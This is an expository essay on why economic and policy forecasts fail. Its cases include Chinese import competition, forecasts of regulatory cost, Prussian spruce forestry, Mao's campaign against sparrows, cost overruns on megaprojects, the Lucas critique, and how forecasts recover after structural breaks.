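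In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured how Chinese imports affected 722 local labour markets in the US. To calculate each area's exposure, they divided the growth in Chinese imports in each industry by the number of Americans working in it, then averaged the results, weighting each industry by its share of local employment. If furniture imports from China rose by $20,000 per US furniture worker, a town with a tenth of its workers in furniture would have an exposure of $2,000 per worker from that industry. Imports might also have risen because Americans were buying more of everything, so the economists used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from changes in China.

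The share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points for every $1,000 per worker of extra exposure to Chinese imports over a decade. Unemployment rose and more people left the labour force, but few moved away. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that 2.0–2.4 million jobs were lost between 1999 and 2011, including those at suppliers and local businesses.

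The national totals are the weakest part of this work. Comparing towns shows that exposed places did worse than others, but not how many jobs the country lost, because trade with China may have created jobs everywhere. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) used a general equilibrium model in which moving is slow and difficult for workers, and estimated that the country lost about 550,000 manufacturing jobs but gained slightly overall. *US Exports and Employment* (Feenstra, Ma and Xu, 2019) found that growing US exports created almost as many jobs as Chinese imports destroyed, though many of those exports would presumably have grown anyway.

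In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) used confidential census records and found that about 40% of the lost manufacturing jobs were at workplaces that stayed open and switched to services such as research or wholesaling. Cities with many graduates gained service jobs, but much of the Midwest and South did not.

Even if these challenges are correct, the original expectation about mobility was wrong. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed individual workers to 2019 and found that import competition had made people less likely to move. Employment in the exposed places had recovered by then, but mostly because young people and immigrants had taken service jobs there.

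### The cost of regulation

Economists underestimated how much Chinese imports would harm some workers. Official forecasts of the cost of regulation have more often been too high than too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them on pollution or safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

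Some of these overestimates are less encouraging than they look, because a rule's total cost can come in low when firms disobey it or when there was less pollution to remove than officials thought, and then the benefits are smaller too. Harrington and colleagues found that US agencies underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. But forecasters consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as taxes or tradable permits.

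The best-known case is the US programme to cut sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Under a 1990 law, power stations needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could buy and sell the permits. Forecasters at the time expected the programme to cost several billion dollars a year. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimated the cost at about $1 billion a year by 2010. Forecasters had also expected permits to sell for hundreds of dollars a ton, but the price fell below $100 in 1996.

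Carlson and colleagues found that power companies missed most of the possible gains from trading in its first two years, although people often credit it for the savings. Much of the saving came from low-sulphur coal, which had become cheap to ship from Wyoming after the government deregulated the railways in 1980. A rule requiring every plant to install a particular filter would have prevented that saving. Cost forecasts for flexible rules tend to be too high because forecasters can only cost known methods, while firms can look for cheaper ones.

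### Predicting the results of experiments

In all these cases, somebody had to estimate what would have happened without the policy. A randomised experiment avoids this because its control group shows what happens without the intervention. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid almost 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the incentives. Some earned a little more for each hundred presses, some earned money for charity, and others were told how well previous participants had done. The researchers asked 208 academic experts to predict the average score under 15 of these schemes.

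The experts' average forecast was close to the results, with a correlation of about 0.77, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Professors with more citations did no better than others. As a group, the experts came closer to the actual scores than students and online workers did, but non-experts ranked the schemes just as well.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, analysed 126 trials covering 23 million people. The trials were run by two US "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as rewording a letter to get more people to sign up for a benefit. On average, the changes raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar trials published in academic journals. Most of the gap arose because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Academics who forecast the nudge units' results overestimated them, as anyone who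 had learned from the journals would, while people who worked in nudge units were nearly right.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found the same optimism across a much wider range of studies. The average forecast still helped predict which treatments would work best. Specialists in a study's field were no more accurate than other academics, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

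## Why do large plans have consequences their planners did not foresee?

When a government reorganises farming or forestry, it relies on a forecast that if it takes certain measures, a certain result will follow. But the plan changes many things at once, and people respond to the changes. It also usually applies everywhere, which leaves no control group like the one a team can keep when it rewords a letter.

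In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton identified five reasons such forecasts go wrong. The simplest is ignorance. When chemists introduced CFCs as a safe refrigerant around 1930, nobody knew enough about the upper atmosphere to predict damage to the ozone layer. Another is error, often from assuming that past patterns will continue. British governments made this error when they based budgets on forecasts that productivity growth would return to its old rate.

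Merton's third cause, the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people can want the immediate result too much to consider the later ones. A council that freezes rents to help today's tenants may not consider who will build the next flats. Strong values can have the same effect. Merton took his example from Max Weber, who argued that Protestants worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and so built up the wealth that eventually undermined their austere way of life. The last cause is that people hear a prediction and act differently because of it.

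### Forecasts that change the outcome

Merton's example of a self-defeating prediction was Karl Marx's claim that wealth would become concentrated while workers grew poorer. In Merton's view, the claim encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. In 1948 Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

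A forecast can be impossible to judge if people act to prevent what it predicts. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Either the repairs had worked or the danger had been small. The economist John Quiggin later noted that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious failures, which suggests that the warnings were exaggerated. He could make that comparison only because some people had ignored the warnings, since if everyone acts on a warning, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

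Forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose that when farmers expect a wheat price of £F a ton, they plant an amount that makes the actual price £(300 − 0.5F). They currently expect £240, so the price will be £180 if no forecast is published. If a ministry publishes a forecast of £180, farmers plant less and the price rises to £210. If it publishes £200 instead, the price is £200, as forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast that remains correct after publication exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that people respond smoothly to the published number.

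If the response to a public forecast is all or nothing, it can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose a bank will fail unless a regulator rescues it, and the regulator will rescue it only if economists publicly predict that it will fail. A public forecast of failure will be wrong because it prompts the rescue, and a public forecast of survival will be wrong because no rescue comes.

### Knowledge that planners lack

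The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner can never gather the knowledge needed for a good plan. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. Collecting more statistics wouldn't solve the problem, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important to a decision.

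Hayek thought that prices solve much of the problem. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people around the world use less tin without knowing why. The American acid-rain programme worked partly this way, since its designers could leave power companies to discover the cheap Wyoming coal. Economists forecasting the effects of a new technology face much the same difficulty as Hayek's planner, because they work with averages for whole industries while individual firms and workers discover what the technology is good for.

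Prices convey only what somebody buys or sells, however. No market in 1958 put a price on the insects that sparrows ate.

The political scientist James Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, added that governments remake the world to fit their simplified picture of it. To tax and conscript people, officials need standard surnames, maps and measures, which make a society "legible" to them. Scott considered these simplifications ordinary and often useful. He argued that they lead to full-scale disaster only when combined with an overconfident faith in scientific planning, a state willing to impose its plans by force, and a society too weak to resist.

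Scott argued that large plans fail because every working system depends on informal know-how that no plan includes. His evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees can almost halt production by following the rules exactly.

Scott, unlike Hayek, did not conclude that markets should take over. He wrote that large companies simplify too, with the difference that "for capitalists, simplification must pay." He picked his main cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often plans fail.

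### Germany's planted forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much revenue their forests would yield each year. Scott's chapter on forestry describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree, and the nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated the timber in a standard tree and drew up tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest.

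Foresters next began to make the forests resemble the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of one species and age in straight rows, most often Norway spruce. For one generation of trees, which could take eighty years to mature, the plan reversed the decline in the wood supply and made harvests predictable. Foresters had at first seen spruce as a way to restore exhausted mixed forests, but it was so profitable that few of them returned to growing mixed forests. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines that had been left out of the tables.

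The second generation of spruce often grew less well. The first had apparently relied on soil that the old mixed forest had built up over centuries, and the foresters had cleared away the dead wood that did much to renew it. Rows of identical trees were also more vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialise in spruce. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes put the loss of production at 20–30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

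That figure does not describe German forests as a whole. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, found that growth on the region's oldest experimental plots had sped up since 1870, which they attribute to warmer temperatures and longer growing seasons. Spruce on worn-out soil may still have grown more slowly than it would have on good soil, but the loss is harder to measure than Scott's account suggests. Scott also says that the word *Waldsterben* (forest death) entered German to describe the worst of these plantations. The botanist Otto Kandler, in *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, traces it instead to a later scare about air pollution and argues that a decade of research refuted the scare.

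The point about vulnerability is better supported. Germany's spruce stocks fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022 while its pine stocks grew, according to Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025). Drought and bark beetles caused much of the decline.

Better foresight might not have changed the plan. At 3% interest, losing a quarter of a harvest eighty years from now is equivalent to losing about 2% of a harvest today. A forester who cared only about revenue might still have planted spruce even if they had known exactly what would happen to the soil.

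### When people respond to the measure

People often change their behaviour when somebody measures it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. He was writing about the money supply, whose relationship to incomes and interest rates had looked stable until policymakers began to rely on it. Robert Lucas soon made a related argument about economic models in general.

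Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats, since banks can legally respond to a limit on one kind of lending by offering another. The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing at about the same time, was more concerned with corruption. He argued that the more a government bases decisions on a number, the more people will manipulate the number and distort the work it is supposed to measure.

In England, the government told ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that inspectors found about a third of services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. But Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) compared English hospitals with Scottish ones, which faced less pressure, and found that England's targets did shorten waits for treatment.

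China set targets for grain in the late 1950s. Local officials who needed to please their superiors reported harvests much larger than the real ones, and the government based its plans on those reports.

### The campaign against sparrows

While Chinese leaders were drafting a long-term farm plan in 1955, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain. Mao added sparrows to a list of four pests to eliminate, with rats, flies and mosquitoes. In 1958 millions of people destroyed nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

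The planners assumed that fewer sparrows would mean more grain, which would have been reasonable if the number of insects had stayed the same. But sparrows feed insects to their young, and in spring and summer insects can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated how killing sparrows affected harvests. Nobody had counted sparrows in each county before the campaign, so they used modern birdwatchers' sightings and data on climate and soil to estimate how suitable each county was for sparrows. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after the killing began. Their crop figures came from county histories compiled in the 1990s, when officials had little reason left to exaggerate. The sample covers 610 rural counties.

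Between 1958 and 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat, relative to average output. Production of sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less harm, rose in the same counties. This is consistent with insects causing the losses, but the government also gave farmers another reason to grow sweet potatoes when it began allowing them on private plots after 1960.

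The state then took more grain from the counties that had lost the most, probably because officials expected the campaign to have raised harvests there. In 1960, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people, almost a tenth of that year's average death rate. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the Great Famine's crop losses and nearly two million of its deaths (6.5%) to the campaign. They doubt that killing sparrows would have caused so many deaths without the grain quotas.

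The evidence on harvests is stronger than the evidence on deaths. No county-level records of pest outbreaks survive, so the role of insects is an inference. Places that suit sparrows also tend to suit the other three pests, which makes the effects of killing each one hard to separate, though killing rats should have raised harvests. For 1958–61 as a whole, the effect on deaths is statistically significant when Frank and colleagues compare the more suitable half of counties with the rest, but not when they use the full range of suitability scores. The national totals are also scaled up from differences between counties, like the estimates of jobs lost to Chinese imports, so two million deaths is a rough figure.

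Chinese biologists anticipated the second-order effects of Mao's campaign against sparrows, although VoxDev, a website about development economics, blames the catastrophe on a failure to anticipate them. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import sparrows to replace them. The government went ahead. Even in 1960, a vice-premier said that crop yields were growing steadily and that the campaign had clearly succeeded. Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests that spring, after scientists protested again, and China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

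### Railways, bridges and budgets

Most large plans are for things like railways and dams, and their usual failures are much less terrible. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in seventy years. A later study found that, on average, new railways carried about half as many passengers as forecast, while traffic on new roads was about 10% higher than forecast. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

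The 2002 study, subtitled *Error or Lie?*, favored lying as the explanation. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that honest mistakes would fall both above and below the true cost, and that forecasters would have learned from them over seventy years. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, found some direct evidence when he interviewed forecasters who said their superiors had pressed them to revise the numbers until a project looked worthwhile. In *On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present Forecasts* (2005), the economic historian Stanley Engerman writes that the first cost projections for public works were often deliberately low to make the projects politically acceptable.

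Flyvbjerg's later work gives more weight to sincere optimism. His critics, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object that he often measures overruns from an early estimate, made before anyone had decided what to build. If a city later adds two stations to a railway, the extra cost is not a forecasting error in the usual sense.

Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed that overruns can also arise without lies or optimism. Suppose that every proposed railway would really cost £100 million, and that honest engineers estimate £80 million, £100 million or £120 million equally often. If ministers approve only projects with estimates of £100 million or less, the average approved estimate is £90 million, and the approved railways together cost 11% more than estimated. The estimates that were too high belong to railways that nobody built, so they never appear in the data. This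 weakens the argument that one-sided errors must be dishonest. Selection probably explains only part of the overruns on real railways, because it could produce overruns that large only if the original estimates were very unreliable.

### Plans that work

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman criticised the conclusion that ambitious plans should not be tried because of cases like these. He found that opponents of reforms such as extending the vote and creating the welfare state had used the same three arguments for two centuries. They said that reform would make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something more valuable (jeopardy). Hirschman accepted that some reforms do backfire, but he thought that people claimed this far more often than it happened. He also thought that they had come to treat "unintended" as if it meant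 "harmful", which Merton had not done.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer would take more risks and cancel out the benefit of safety rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested this on American seat-belt laws and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had predicted, and that drivers did not become noticeably more reckless.

Large plans can succeed too. Engerman recalls that Thomas Jefferson called the proposed Erie Canal "little short of madness". The canal cost more than planned, but tolls soon repaid the expense. The most impressive success is the eradication of smallpox. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, the disease infected at least ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

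The smallpox campaign had many of the features that Scott distrusted. It was global and run by experts, and in South Asia some teams vaccinated people by force. Smallpox was an easier target than malaria because the virus infects only humans and almost always causes a visible rash. People can carry malaria without symptoms, and mosquitoes spread it. The WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT. That campaign cleared the disease from many countries, but mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1969 the WHO gave up on worldwide eradication.

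The smallpox campaign's managers also changed their plan when it wasn't working. They had meant to rely mainly on vaccinating at least 80% of people in every affected country. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in Nigeria who was short of vaccine, instead looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This stopped the outbreak with much less vaccine, and the method spread. In India, health workers reported enormous numbers of vaccinations, but the disease persisted, partly because they kept vaccinating people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren. Managers began to judge progress by the number of cases and paid rewards to people who reported one.

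A smallpox team could see within weeks whether an outbreak had stopped, but a German forester had to wait most of a century to see how the second crop grew. Chinese officials could have learned from the 1959 harvest, but many of the people reporting it were afraid to give the true figure.

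## Why do models fitted to the past fail when the economy changes?

China's planners in 1959 used false figures. Economists with accurate figures can also go wrong if they rely on a relationship that breaks down once a government tries to exploit it, as Goodhart warned. The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. By the early 1970s, all the large forecasting models included a version of it, and simulations implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

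In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that simulations using models fitted to past data could provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy, however well those models had forecast before.

### When policy changes what people expect

Suppose that only surprises affect unemployment. When prices rise faster than firms expected, each firm mistakes part of the rise for extra demand for its own product, and hires more people:

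unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation has varied around 2% for years, so people expect 2%. Putting 2 into the equation for expected inflation gives unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. An economist who has data only on inflation and unemployment will find that this line fits them well. The government then asks what would happen if it let inflation rise to 6%.

| | Inflation (%) | Expected inflation (%) | Unemployment according to the fitted line (%) | Actual unemployment (%) |
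|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| First year, while the rise is a surprise | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Once people expect it | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The line works only as long as the policy surprises people. After that, unemployment is back where it started and inflation is 4 points higher. The economist could fit a new line to the new data, 8 − 0.5 × inflation, but it would fail in the same way if the government used it.

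The 0.5 can change as well. In Lucas's own version, which has output in place of unemployment, sellers see only the price of their own product and have to guess how much of any surprise rise is general inflation. The share they put down to demand for their own product is

variance of individual prices ÷ (variance of individual prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, sellers treat half of a surprise price rise as real demand. If an erratic policy makes the variance of the general price level four times as large, they treat only a fifth of it as real demand, and output responds less than half as strongly as before.

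The Lucas critique, as economists now call it, also applies to models that understate a policy's effect. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affected firms' spending on equipment, treating each credit as permanent. But a government that offers a credit in a recession wants firms to think it is temporary, so that they buy now instead of later. Lucas calculated that if such a credit typically lasted one year and then stayed off for five, switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implied. This figure assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would make it smaller.

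Lucas acknowledged that the models forecast well in the short term. He thought this was because forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, so that in practice the parameters drifted along with the economy. But he pointed out that this success was no evidence of long-run accuracy, because if parameters can keep drifting at random, the uncertainty about their future values has no limit. Keynesian economists questioned how much his critique explained of the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together.

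New technology fits awkwardly into this argument. Lucas's case rests on people adapting to a policy they understand, and he thought economists could predict a policy's effects only if it followed a rule that everybody knew. Inventions don't arrive according to an announced rule. In a footnote, he set technological change aside as a different source of drift, which a series of random steps would probably describe well.

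### Models built on tastes and technology

Lucas expected some numbers to stay the same when policy changes, such as people's willingness to work more now and less later, or how well goods keep in storage. Over the following decades, economists used numbers like these to build dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy. Many central banks use one. To study a new policy, the economist recalculates everyone's plans under that policy instead of extrapolating from past trends.

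This deals with the critique only if the tastes and technology stay the same, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Estimating time-varying DSGE models using minimum distance methods* (Giraitis, Kapetanios and colleagues) let the parameters of a standard US model change over time and found that many changed substantially. An earlier version of the work, *From time-varying macro-dynamics to time-varying estimates of DSGE parameters* (Theodoridis, Yates and colleagues, 2012), reported that the parameters for how slowly prices and wages adjust moved a lot, as did the cost to firms of changing their investment plans. The rate at which households discount the future hardly moved.

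That pattern makes sense because patience is plausibly a taste, while how often a shop reprints its price list is a decision. The shop has good reason to reprint more often when inflation is high, so a model that treats the frequency as fixed is open to the objection Lucas made to the Phillips curve.

Estimates can also change when nothing fundamental has changed. Canova, Ferroni and Matthes (2015), in *Approximating time varying structural models with time invariant structures*, list many studies that found unstable parameters, but warn that the cause may be a constant structure that was modelled incorrectly. If a model leaves out something that matters, its other parameters have to change to compensate. Trade economists face a related problem when they infer a country's tastes from what it already buys.

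Some economists conclude that the profession became too strict about building every part of a model from individual decisions. Wren-Lewis (2013), in *More on the illusion of superiority*, argues that such a model can be improved by adding a feature that the data support, even if no theory explains it yet.

### When the average moves

Lucas was concerned with changes in policy. David Hendry and Michael Clements studied which changes, whatever their cause, do the most damage to forecasts. They define forecast failure as forecasts being significantly worse than expected from the model's fit to past data, and they trace most of it to one kind of change.

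Take the steady-state equation for growth again, with y for growth in percent and m for the average to which it returns:

y(t) = m + 0.5 × (y(t−1) − m) + noise

Growth has been steady at 2% when m rises from 2 to 4 and stays there. A lasting change of this sort in the average is a location shift. The forecaster doesn't know about it and keeps using 2. Leaving out the noise, this is what follows:

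| Year after the shift | Actual growth | Old model's forecast | Its error | "Same as last year" | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 2.88 | 1.00 | 3.75 | 0.13 |

The forecast is too low by 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 every year, whatever growth was the year before. Growth is moving toward its new average of 4, but the forecaster's equation still puts each forecast halfway between the previous year's growth and the old average of 2. The OBR's productivity forecasts after 2008 went wrong in much the same way, except that the average had fallen instead of risen.

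A change in the other parameter is much less harmful. If the 0.5 became 0.9 while m stayed at 2, the forecast error would be 0.4 × (y(t−1) − 2) plus noise. Since growth averages 2, the extra errors cancel out over time, although individual errors get larger. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, demonstrate the contrast in a simulated economy with two variables. They changed every intercept and feedback parameter by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise without changing the averages, and the graph looked almost the same. Then they changed only the averages, by three times the standard deviation, and the graph looked completely different.

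Leaving out a relevant variable, or estimating its effect imprecisely, therefore does not usually cause a sudden failure. Those faults also make a model fit the past badly, so its users already know roughly how inaccurate it is. But the simulation separates changes that tend to occur together. A technology that changed how an economy responds to shocks would probably also change its average growth rate.

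Britain's money supply underwent a location shift from 1984, when banks began to pay interest on current accounts and people kept much more money in them. A model that had worked for almost a decade did not include this interest rate, and quarter after quarter it forecast a fall in the real money supply during the fastest rise on record. Hendry (2004) notes in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* that forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data after a shift of this kind.

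### Getting forecasts back on track

Forecasters still use models, even though "same as last year" recovers so quickly, because the simple rule does worse in stable times. When m isn't moving, the model's only error is the noise, while the simple rule also misses growth's predictable move halfway back to the average. The variance of growth is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 1.33, times that of the noise. Missing the halfway move adds a quarter of growth's variance to the rule's error variance, making it a third higher than the model's.

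Forecasters can recover from a shift without replacing the model. The simplest way is an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the example, the model's forecast was 1 too low in year 1, so the forecaster adds 1 in year 2 and gets 3.5, which is correct. The corrected forecast equals last year's growth plus half of last year's change in growth, so it no longer depends on the mistaken 2. But the latest error also contains noise, which the correction carries into the next forecast. Averaging several past errors reduces the noise but slows the recovery.

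| Method | Error in years 1 to 5 after the shift, ignoring noise | Error variance in stable times (noise = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| "Same as last year" | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 1.33 |
| Old model plus its latest error | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| Old model plus the average of its last four errors | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 |

Whether a correction improves the forecast depends on how large the shift is compared with the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the old model's average squared error after the shift is 5, with 4 from the noise and 1 from the shift. The error of a "same as last year" forecast settles at 5.33, so the old model is still more accurate.

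*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) compares the methods on British data from the Great Recession. The "corrected" row uses the same estimated model, rewritten in terms of changes so that the old averages drop out. The figures are typical errors in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

| Method | GDP growth, 2008–11 | Unemployment, 2009–14 |
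|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Same model, corrected | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| No change from last period | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The correction nearly halved the error for growth but made the unemployment forecasts worse. Output fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in output had raised unemployment from 7% to 10%. A model that predicted unemployment from output would have failed. The model in the table used the gap between the real interest rate and growth, whose relationship with unemployment had held for 150 years. The Bank of England's very low interest rates kept that gap from widening as much as it would have from the recession alone.

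So a forecaster has to guess whether a shift has happened, and early data can be misleading. A single unusual figure isn't enough to tell a location shift from a measurement error, and the two require opposite responses. Any rule that adapted quickly would have produced misleading forecasts from Britain's first post-pandemic productivity figures.

Which method forecasts best also depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Clements and Hendry describe a test of the Norwegian central bank's model against a simple rule that, in effect, extends the latest change. The bank's model did best over a single stretch of twelve quarters. When the testers split the same period into three and restarted the forecasts for each part, the simple rule did best, because it had more chances to start after a shift. None of these methods can predict a shift, so they would not have predicted the recessions that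 forecasters missed a year ahead. They help even less with a ten-year forecast for AI, because much of the decade will pass before there is a run of past errors to correct it with.

### Expectations inside the model

A location shift causes problems for any model, but Hendry and Grayham Mizon think it is especially damaging to DSGE models. *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) sets out the argument, and *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, on VoxEU, explains it more simply.

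In a DSGE model, what people do today depends on what they expect to happen later, and economists usually assume that these expectations are right on average. That is reasonable if the future resembles the past. If the average has moved without anyone knowing, people will make the same kind of mistake as the forecaster in the table, and the model does not allow for such mistakes.

The trouble spreads because expectations form chains. The price of a share today depends on the price people expect next year, which depends on what they will then expect for the year after. Modellers shorten the chain with the law of iterated expectations, under which a person's best guess today of what they will guess next year is the same as their guess today. For example, someone who puts a fair coin's chance of heads at 50% today expects to put it at 50% tomorrow. But if somebody secretly swaps the coin overnight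 for one that lands heads 60% of the time, today's expectation is no longer a sound guide to tomorrow's. VoxEU compares a model that breaks down under such a change to a fire station that burns down whenever there is a fire, because it fails when it is needed.

Hendry and Mizon show that such shifts are common. British unemployment between 1860 and 2011 falls into four periods with clearly different averages, highest between the world wars and lowest from the Second World War to 1979. They also point out that shifts are hard to diagnose. In their simulations, quite different combinations of parameter changes produced nearly identical V-shaped slumps, so people living through one could not tell for a long time what had changed. The Bank of England's main model broke down in the financial crisis, and the Bank replaced it with a similar one.

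When people have no idea that the coin will change, the assumption that their beliefs are right on average fails, and most DSGE models depend on that assumption. But it seems too strong to say that the mathematics itself fails, because these people can still make consistent plans based on their mistaken belief, and an economist can model them doing so.

### Is constant structure a fact?

Morten Nyboe Tabor, who works with the economist Roman Frydman, extends the argument from forecasting to economic theory in *Fixed Models in a Changing World*. Economists often defend constant parameters as one more simplification, since all models leave things out. Tabor replies that economists who assume a constant structure are making a factual claim about the economy, which they could test but seldom do. If the claim is false, researchers will find puzzles in the data and invent explanations for them,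 when the puzzles arise only because the structure changed.

Forecast errors are the first of Tabor's three examples. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that US inflation forecasters, like the growth forecasters who failed Nordhaus's test, adjusted their forecasts too slowly, so their revisions predicted their errors. Economists have proposed many theories of slow or limited attention to explain this.

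In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor reports what he and Frydman found when they split the data. A coefficient of zero means that revisions don't predict errors.

| Period | Coefficient on forecast revisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| 1980–2019 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For 2020–21 the coefficient was positive and statistically significant, but it was based on only eight observations. When Frydman and Tabor used an algorithm to identify when the relationship changed, they found a significant positive link only from 1972 to early 1974. On this evidence, the link that so many theories treat as a fact to be explained was mostly limited to the 1970s.

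The gap between the first two subsample coefficients is about 1.05, with a standard error of roughly 0.6, so it falls a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other researchers have found similar instability, however. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that equations of this kind often do poorly on data outside the sample and could not have helped anyone improve forecasts at the time. The exceptions included a lasting bias in interest rate forecasts. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) reports two further studies. In one, allowing for breaks reversed the original conclusion, and in the other, the bias in the ECB's inflation forecasts was concentrated in periods when inflation was above 1.8%.

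Tabor's second example is share prices, which swing much more than dividends do. A textbook formula makes the difficulty clear:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (return that investors require − growth of dividends)

A share that will pay a $3 dividend is worth $100 if investors require a 7% return and expect dividends to grow by 4%. If the price jumps to $150, either investors now accept a 6% return or they now expect dividends to grow by 5%. In a model with a constant structure, rational investors have little reason to change their minds about long-run growth, so economists have mostly concluded that the required return varies a lot. But in surveys, a large share of the movement in prices relative to earnings coincides with changes in what investors expect companies to earn. One would expect this if new technologies and regulations keep changing which companies make money. Tabor cites the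 dispute over AI companies' share prices as a current example, while accepting that required returns move too. *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Frydman, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which the link between dividends and prices itself changes unforeseeably.

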